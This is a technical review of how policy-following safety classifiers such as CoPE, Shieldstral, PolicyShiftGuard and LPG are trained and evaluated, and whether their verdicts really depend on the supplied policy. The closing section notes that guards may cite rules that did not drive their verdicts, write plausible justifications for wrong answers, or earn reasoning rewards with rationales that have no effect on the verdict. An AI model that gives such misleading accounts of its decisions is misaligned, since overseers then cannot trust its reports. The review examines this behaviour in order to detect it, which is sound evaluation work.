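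Chakrabarti's group could probably decide between these explanations without another test. Its test set combines held-out posts with held-out variants of the policies, which means many posts should have opposite labels under different variants. The paper says it reports scores for each policy as well as averages, but its tables give only averages. Counting how often CoPE labels such a post correctly under both variants would measure policy reading much more directly than an F1 of 91%.

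### Stable verdicts in the Bluesky study

Majumdar and colleagues gave general-purpose models four versions of Bluesky's policy. The shortest contained only the labels, such as "rude" or "threat", and a sentence describing each. The others added the reasons behind the rules, detailed notes on what each label covers, or both. On 1,000 random posts, 95% of gemma4's verdicts and 96% of qwen3.5's were the same under all four versions.

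The same study found that detailed instructions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. This halving and the 95% stability of verdicts largely reflect the same change. With the full policy, gemma4 caught 67% of the 27 unsafe posts with a precision of 42%, so it flagged about 43 of the 1,000 posts. If it had flagged twice as many with the labels alone, dropping the extra 43 would change only 4.3% of its verdicts. Stability of 95% is therefore close to the highest possible with such a halving, and would be similar for any model on a sample with so few violations.

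Majumdar's group interprets the pattern favorably, arguing that the short descriptions are enough to classify most posts and that the details correct mistakes on the rest. For example, the notes on "rude" allow crude language that isn't an attack on anyone, so a model that reads them should stop flagging a post that swears about the weather. F1 on the random posts rose by up to 25% as the instructions became more detailed.

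The rival interpretation is that a word like "threat" was enough for the models to apply their default notion of it, and the longer text only made them flag less often. A model that flags less often drops its least certain flags first, and most of these are likely to be false alarms, so its F1 would also rise.

The passages a model cites don't settle whether it reads the policy. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to quote the policy passages behind their verdicts on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Gemma4 never cited 50.3% of the policy's 177 rules, and qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%. But many of the rules, such as the ban on creating new accounts to evade a suspension, could hardly apply to a single post. A model that quotes a passage after giving its verdict may also have reached that verdict for another reason.

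The group already has data for a better check, because its prompt asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with every verdict. Researchers could remove the least confident flags from the labels-only version until as many posts remain flagged as with the full policy. If F1 then matches the full-policy result, the policy's details did little more than raise the model's threshold for flagging.

The deciding test would be to reverse one of the policy's details, so that one version allows undirected swearing and another counts it as rude. A model that reads the notes should change its verdicts only on posts with undirected swearing, while a model that has only become more cautious would treat both versions alike. Researchers would have to select posts that the edit affects, since a random sample would contain few of them. A further run with no policy or label names would show how much of the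 baseline performance comes from the default notion. The study can't measure this because every version includes the labels.

The test of Llama Guard 4 comes closer to a policy swap. Majumdar's group ran the guard once with its own taxonomy and once with Bluesky's policy. With Bluesky's policy, it flagged 4.5% of the posts from verified organizations, down from 15.3%, and all of these posts were safe. It also flagged 54.9% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated, up from 47.6%. A general change in caution would have moved both figures in the same direction, so the guard must have used something in the new policy, though perhaps only the category names. Its F1 on random posts with Bluesky's policy was only 0.24, far below its base model's score.

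### What the CoPE-B-A4B release reports

Zentropi describes steerability, the ability to follow different policies on the same content, as the main improvement in CoPE-B-A4B over the first CoPE model. The model card includes no measurement of steerability, but Zentropi says there that a dedicated benchmark will follow. The scores in the card are averages over seven harm areas. CoPE-B-A4B has an F1 of 81%, compared with 80% for the first CoPE model, 78% for GPT-5.4, and 76% for the general-purpose model that Zentropi fine-tuned.

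The one-point gain over the first model is too small to mean much. The test set is probably small, since every published recall for drugs is a multiple of 1/30, and those for toxicity and violence fit totals of 33 and 39 violations. With 30 violations, each miss lowers recall by 3.3 points. The labels also affect the scores more than the choice between the two CoPE models does. The first CoPE model scores 81% on hate speech and 77% on toxicity on this newer test set, which Zentropi relabeled with help from language models, compared with 91% and 90% in the original paper.

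The five-point gain over the base model is more informative. Precision rose from 67% to 74% while recall stayed at 90%, so a different cutoff probably doesn't explain the gain. Scores rose by 15 points for toxicity and 12 for violence, but fell by 5 for drugs and 6 for sexual content.

The CoPE team defines toxicity unusually narrowly, as incivility toward other people in the conversation. General-purpose models performed as one would expect if they applied a broader definition. GPT-5.4, for example, caught every violation, but only 41% of its flags were correct. CoPE-B-A4B caught 85% of violations, and 76% of its flags were correct. It may have followed the policy it was given, or it may have learned the narrow definition in training, which covered toxicity. Zentropi says that the test policies share no text with the training policies, but a reworded policy can still contain the same definition.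 To distinguish these explanations, one could give the guard a broad definition of toxicity and check whether it starts flagging rude remarks about celebrities who aren't in the conversation.

Zentropi recommends rewriting policies when switching between its models, because the wording that works best for one may not suit another. It also suggests that users can overcome the drop on sexual content with a policy better matched to their labeled data. This is sensible advice for operators, but adjusting a policy to suit a guard can raise that guard's score, so evaluators should give every model in a comparison either the same unadjusted text or the same amount of adjustment.

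ROOST, which added CoPE-B-A4B to its collection of open models, reports only speed results from its own testing. It says that the field lacks reliable benchmarks for safety models, and that the problem is harder when models must apply a supplied policy. According to the model card *CoPE-A*, the developers of the first CoPE model relied largely on internal tests because most benchmarks don't publish their labeling criteria. Outsiders can't rerun those tests with a control.

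### What the Shieldstral release reports

*Shieldstral* includes a test meant to measure adaptability. Each case pairs a text with a question such as "Does this text describe any form of deliberate physical harm?" In the positive cases, the text describes the harm named in the question. In the negative cases, it describes a related harm, such as kidnapping, so the correct answer is "no" even though the text is harmful. Shieldstral has an F1 of 91.3%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b has 94.1%.

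The design makes every negative case a conflict item. A guard that flags anything harmful would answer "yes" every time, and its F1 would depend only on the share of positive cases. On a separate validation set, a base model that always answered "no" was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of those cases are positive. Always answering "yes" would then give an F1 of about 77%. If the main test has a similar balance, Shieldstral's F1 of 91.3% is well above what a guard could achieve by flagging anything harmful, which is evidence that Shieldstral uses the question.

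The developers' account of where this ability came from is less convincing. They report that adding synthetic training data, with texts labeled under closely related categories, raised F1 on the validation set from 61.1% to 84.4%. They attribute the gain to genuine generalization, since the test categories differ from those in training. The published precision, recall and accuracy make it possible to estimate how many negative cases each version flagged:

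| Version | Positive cases flagged | Negative cases flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training data only | 46% | About 9% | 61.1% |
| With synthetic data added | 95% | About 50% | 84.4% |
| Final merged model | 86% | About 13% | 88.7% |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | 77% |

The synthetic data made the guard much more likely to answer "yes", including on half of the cases where the harm was of the wrong kind. F1 rose by 23 points, but Youden's J rose only from about 37% to 45%. J then rose to about 73% when the developers merged the weights of this version with those of the earlier one and a general-purpose model, while F1 rose by only four points.

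The questions are also much simpler than most operators' policies. A one-sentence question about physical harm has no exceptions, thresholds or permissions, so the 91.3% shows that Shieldstral can tell one kind of harm from another when asked. The test also keeps the question fixed and changes the text, unlike the synthetic training data, which asks different questions about the same text. Asking both questions about each test text would create flip pairs with almost no extra labeling, because the developers already know which of the two categories each text belongs to.

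## Whether training and reasoning improve policy following

Shieldstral's developers trained it partly on texts that each appear with two questions, one answered "yes" and the other "no". The label changes while the text stays the same, so a guard can't learn the label from the text alone. Other teams build training data on the same principle.

### Training on contradictory labels

Suppose a post appears in the training data under five policies, two of which prohibit it. A guard that ignores the policy has to give the same probability of a violation each time, and its best choice is 40%. Its average loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, is then

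−(0.4 × ln 0.4 + 0.6 × ln 0.6) ≈ 0.67.

When the same post has different labels under different policies, a guard has to use the policy to bring its training loss close to 0. Training adjusts the guard to lower this loss, so the contradictory labels push it toward using the policy. If each post came with only one policy, the guard could bring the loss close to 0 without reading the policy.

Chakrabarti and colleagues call their version Contradictory Example Training and argue that under it a model can be accurate only by strictly following the written policy. On this view, each policy must give one clear answer, even if the policy itself is unwise.

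The argument shows that the guard must use something in the policy text, but the guard may only need to recognize which policy it has received, without interpreting the rules. CoPE's five main policies for each harm area differ in vocabulary, so a model could identify each one from a few distinctive words and apply a boundary it has memorized for that policy. The small variants make this harder, but a model with 9 billion parameters could still plausibly memorize 15 to 25 policies per area.

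The CoPE paper does not isolate the effect of the contradictions in CoPE's training. It compares CoPE with GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and two fixed-taxonomy guards, but gives no scores for Gemma 2 9B, the model that the team fine-tuned, or for a version of CoPE trained without contradictions. Ordinary fine-tuning on carefully labeled posts could therefore account for much of CoPE's performance, and the paper goes too far when it says the results "validate the central premise".

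A suitable ablation would train two guards on the same policies and the same number of examples. One would see each post under several policies, and the other would see each post under only one. If the first did better on flip pairs with held-out policies, the likely cause would be training on posts whose labels change with the policy.

The ablation in *Shieldstral* doesn't settle this either, because both versions learned from contradictory labels. Even the version without synthetic data was trained on harmful texts paired with questions about categories they don't violate. The synthetic data added 4.4 million samples with finer distinctions between categories, but F1 on Aegis v2, an ordinary safety benchmark, fell from 88.5% to 87.1%. Merging the two versions with a general-purpose model raised it to 88.0%.

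### PolicyShiftGuard's pair loss

Song and colleagues added a term to the training loss that compares the guard's responses to two policies directly. They trained PolicyShiftGuard in two stages. The first used 3,000 ordinary examples. The second used 1,908 pairs of prompts with the same image and risk category, where one policy blocks the image and the other passes it. For each pair, the pair loss is

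L = max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)]),

where q⁺ is the prompt with the blocking policy, q⁻ is the prompt with the passing policy, s is the guard's score for answering "violation", and m is the gap the trainers want between the two scores.

Take the anatomical drawing that the family policy blocks and the medical policy passes. Suppose m = 1 and a guard blocks an image when its score is above 0. Four invented guards would have these losses:

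| Guard | Score, family policy | Score, medical policy | Gap | Pair loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the policy | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Responds weakly | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gives both correct verdicts | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Responds strongly but blocks both | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The last guard incurs no pair loss even though it wrongly blocks the drawing under the medical policy. Song's group therefore kept the ordinary loss terms, which train the guard on the correct answer to each prompt separately.

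The ablations give these average F1 scores over the familiar and held-out halves of PolicyShiftBench:

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, fixed presentation of policies | 64.6% | 65.7% |
| First stage, randomized presentation | 65.8% | 72.9% |
| Both stages, without the pair loss | 56.1% | 59.2% |
| Both stages, with the pair loss | 66.7% | 76.9% |

The complete second stage of training, which includes the pair loss, raises F1 by 4.0 points for the 7B model and 0.9 points for the 3B model compared with stopping after the first stage. Without the pair loss, the second stage lowers the 7B model's F1 by 13.7 points, to 59.2%. Adding the pair loss raises it to 76.9%, but most of that 17.7-point gain makes up for the drop.

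The third row also fits poorly with the argument behind CoPE. Both models got worse after training on contradictory labels with ordinary losses, so such labels don't guarantee an improvement. The second stage uses policies written only for training, and the models may have adapted to those and become worse at following the policies in the test.

Randomizing how policies are presented also had mixed effects. In the first stage, Song's group shuffled the order of the policies, their identifiers and the numbers of the risk categories so that the guard couldn't rely on fixed positions. This raised the 7B model's average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered its Policy Shift Score on held-out policies from 67.2% to 57.5%. That score counts a flip pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. The second stage raised it to 70.4%, 3.2 points above the model that had neither randomization nor a second stage.

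The second stage improved the 7B model's paired score on held-out policies but lowered it on familiar ones, from 83.1% to 73.8%. The 3B model's score changed little, rising 2.8 points on familiar policies and falling 1.7 on held-out ones.

The paper doesn't report how much its results vary between training runs. However, scores changed only mildly when the group varied the weights of the loss terms, so the 17.7-point effect is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. The smaller differences are less certain. The ablations also don't test the pair loss after a first stage without randomization, which would have been useful.

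### A new policy list for every example

Li and colleagues changed the policy list for every training example to reduce memorization. LPG's training set has about 40,000 records, roughly half from DynaBench and GuardSet-X and half from general safety datasets. For the second half, they rewrote each dataset's harm categories as one-sentence rules. Each record then got four to ten randomly selected rules in random order, and 30% of the time the list also included one or two rules from another dataset.

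Each training example is meant to have a different policy list, so that the guard can't memorize a label for each list. But individual rules repeat, and an example that violates a rule always has that rule in its list. The published pipeline never removes the violated rule and changes the label, so the yes-or-no label never depends on which rules are in the list. A guard could learn to treat every harmful request as a violation and use the list only to find the number of the rule to cite. This may be why LPG withdrew fewer than half of its flags when Sadhu's group removed the violated rules.

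Li's group did include such cases in its altered version of DynaBench, which also shuffles half of the policy lists.

| Model | Accuracy, original DynaBench | Accuracy, altered version |
|---|---|---|
| LPG-4B | 73.9% | 72.2% |
| DynaGuard-8B | – | 71.8% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 71.8% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.4% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.9% | 63.1% |

If the altered test still has 543 cases, which fits both percentages, LPG got 392 correct and DynaGuard-8B got 390. This difference is too small to rank the two models, although LPG has half as many parameters. The group's check on random variation doesn't help rank them, because it repeats the same 200 items and leaves out DynaGuard-8B.

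LPG's accuracy fell much less than DynaGuard-4B's, which Li's group takes as evidence that LPG's verdicts depend more on the rules. But the altered test has fewer violations, which favors guards that flag fewer cases. Qwen3-4B flags very few, and its accuracy rose by 6 points. LPG probably benefited too. On the original test, it was slightly more accurate than DynaGuard-4B but had a lower F1 (61.3% versus 69.9%), as expected of a guard that misses more violations.

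On GuardSet-X, LPG scores 96.9% and DynaGuard-8B scores 81.7%. LPG's training data included 7,491 records from that benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle policies from elsewhere.

### Learning the format of the test

A guard trained on flip pairs may do well on flip-pair tests because it has learned their format. PolicyShiftGuard's training and test prompts share a template, seven risk categories and the same 53 recorded facts about images. Nearly every policy lists "blocked conditions" and "allowed conditions" in similar terms. A guard could learn to spot the relevant fact in the image and look for it in the blocked list. This involves some reading of the policy, but it might fail on a policy written as ordinary paragraphs.

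PolicyShiftGuard-7B outperforms its base model on two benchmarks from other teams, UnsafeBench and SafeEditBench. On UnsafeBench, an image benchmark with one fixed policy, its F1 is 64.1%, compared with 41.7% for the base model. Both gains show useful transfer, but Song and colleagues tested only the finished guards, so the gains can't be attributed to the pair loss. They report only F1 on SafeEditBench, although they could calculate a paired score there without new labels.

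Piao and colleagues, who also created SafeEditBench, designed SafeGuard-VL to follow arbitrary written policies, but the version that Song's group tested had a Policy Shift Score of only 4.0%. That version was trained with reinforcement learning but without the supervised first stage of the full method, so the complete guard might do better.

*UniGuard* compares text guards on three tests, and the table gives their F1 scores. Wen's group trained the guard PolicyGuard-4B on its own benchmark of web agents, PolicyGuardBench. ATBench consists of longer records of agents' actions.

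| Guard | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 87.6% | 72.0% | 7.1% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 59.3% | 75.5% | 60.5% |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 64.8% | 74.9% | 66.4% |
| UniGuard's base model | 4.3% | 56.7% | 9.8% |

UniGuard's training did not use varied policies. Its developers took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets, rewrote each as a conversation, an agent's record and other formats, and trained the guard to represent versions of the same case similarly. This raised F1 on PolicyGuardBench by 60 points. Much of a guard's score on a policy test can therefore come from familiarity with the type of input and from flagging more often. A guard that flagged every case in DynaBench would score 65.9%, only 9 points below UniGuard's 74.9%.

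LPG also improved on PolicyGuardBench, a differently built test, with an F1 of 77.9% against 53.5% for Qwen3-4B, the model it was built from. But GuardReasoner-8B, which has a fixed taxonomy, scored 77.6%, so training on varied policies doesn't seem to give a particular advantage on this test. Li's group also reports 77.0% for DynaGuard-4B, almost 18 points above the figure in *UniGuard* for the same guard and benchmark. Differences in setup evidently change scores by far more than LPG's lead of less than one point over either guard.

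### When reasoning helps

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others answer immediately. The published comparisons point in different directions:

| Model | Measure | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Flags withdrawn after rule removal | 64% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Policy Shift Score | 4.4% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Policy Shift Score | 18.6% | 29.8% |
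| LPG-4B | Accuracy, altered DynaBench | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, first stage | Policy Shift Score | 70.3% | 50.9% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, second stage | Policy Shift Score | 72.1% | 52.1% |

Reasoning helped all three general-purpose models, though the result for Qwen3.5-4B depends on the metric. Its accuracy and paired score both rose when it reasoned, but its average F1 fell from 47.4% to 31.6%.

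The deployed version of LPG reasons without writing any text. Before answering, it feeds ten of its internal states back into itself, four for the user's intent and six for the relevant rules. This latent reasoning gives 72.2% accuracy, close to the 73.1% with written reasoning, and takes about a fifth of the time. It scores 4 points higher than the version with no reasoning steps, but that version also loses some of the training signals attached to those steps, so the extra computation may not explain the whole gain.

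PolicyShiftGuard shows the opposite effect. The first-stage comparison is fairer because both versions were trained on the same 3,000 examples and differed only in reasoning. In the second stage, the direct version used the pair loss while the reasoning version used reinforcement learning, so the gap between them may come partly from the training method.

These findings are compatible. A general-purpose model that answers immediately has to find the relevant rule and check its exceptions without writing out any steps, and it may apply its default definition of harm instead. Writing out the steps makes it more likely to use the rule. Fine-tuning can teach a model to do these steps without writing them out, at least for a limited family of policies, so written reasoning then helps less.

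That would explain why reasoning stopped helping PolicyShiftGuard, but not why it lowered the paired score by about 20 points. A likely reason is the training rationales, which a language model wrote after receiving the correct answer. Each has three short sentences about the image, the policy and the decision, and doesn't show how to consider a rule and reject it. At test time the guard has to describe the image first, and if it doesn't mention that the drawing is medical, the rest of the rationale may lead to the wrong verdict. The answer is also only a few tokens long, so the reasoning version is trained mostly to reproduce the rationale.

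LPG's rationales also came from a language model that was given the correct verdict, yet written reasoning still helped. LPG had many more training examples, and it has to search long lists of text rules, where intermediate steps may be more useful than in judging an image. The direct version of PolicyShiftGuard also beat the reasoning version on held-out policies, 57.5% to 41.4% after the first stage, so its advantage isn't just memorization of familiar policies.

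Ordinary safety benchmarks provide little evidence about whether training and reasoning improve policy following. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) presents LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that answers in one step and performs about as well as a much larger reasoning guard. The paper suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, or that guards may never have needed it. The first explanation seems more relevant to supplied policies, which can contain unfamiliar exceptions to work through, unlike a question such as "Is this input harmful?"

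Comparisons between different guards are also hard to interpret. *Shieldstral* attributes gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's lead on the paper's adaptability test partly to reasoning that breaks new policies down into familiar ones. But that guard is almost seven times as large as Shieldstral and received a separate policy prompt for each category. Running it at different reasoning settings with the same prompts would show how much the reasoning contributes.

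Reasoning is also slow. Qwen3.5-35B took 0.12 seconds per image when it answered directly and 13.1 seconds when it reasoned. An operator that checks every message before delivery may prefer a fine-tuned guard that answers directly, and reserve reasoning for appeals or doubtful cases.

### Why citing a rule is weak evidence

Like the passages that models quoted in the Bluesky study, a rationale can name a rule that didn't affect the verdict. Suppose the shop's guard flags the unapproved $150 refund only because large refunds look suspicious. The guard can still cite the refund rule, because that rule is in its input.

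Some guards cite a rule only after giving their verdict. LPG writes "unsafe" and then the rule's number, and PolicyShiftGuard writes "true" and then the number of the risk category. The written number can't have influenced the verdict before it, although the guard may have used the rule in its earlier internal computation. Both teams also trained their reasoning versions on rationales that a language model wrote to justify a known answer. This teaches a guard to write convincing justifications, which it could also do for a wrong verdict.

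*ConsisGuard* (2026) proposes a standard called policy execution consistency, which requires the rationale to apply the supplied policy correctly and the verdict to follow from the rationale. This would catch a guard that describes an exception and then ignores it. But a rationale written to fit a verdict can also meet the standard, because it agrees with both the policy and the verdict.

The reinforcement learning that Song's group tried has a similar limit, because a guard could earn the full reward with a rationale that had no effect on its verdict. If the verdict and category were correct, another model judged whether the rationale used the policy's clauses and whether its logic matched the answer.

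Changing the inputs gives better evidence of what a verdict depends on. An evaluator can remove the cited rule and check whether the verdict changes. To test the written reasoning, the evaluator can keep the policy fixed, replace the guard's rationale with one that applies an exception, and let the guard complete its answer. If the verdict stays the same, the guard probably did not rely on the rationale.
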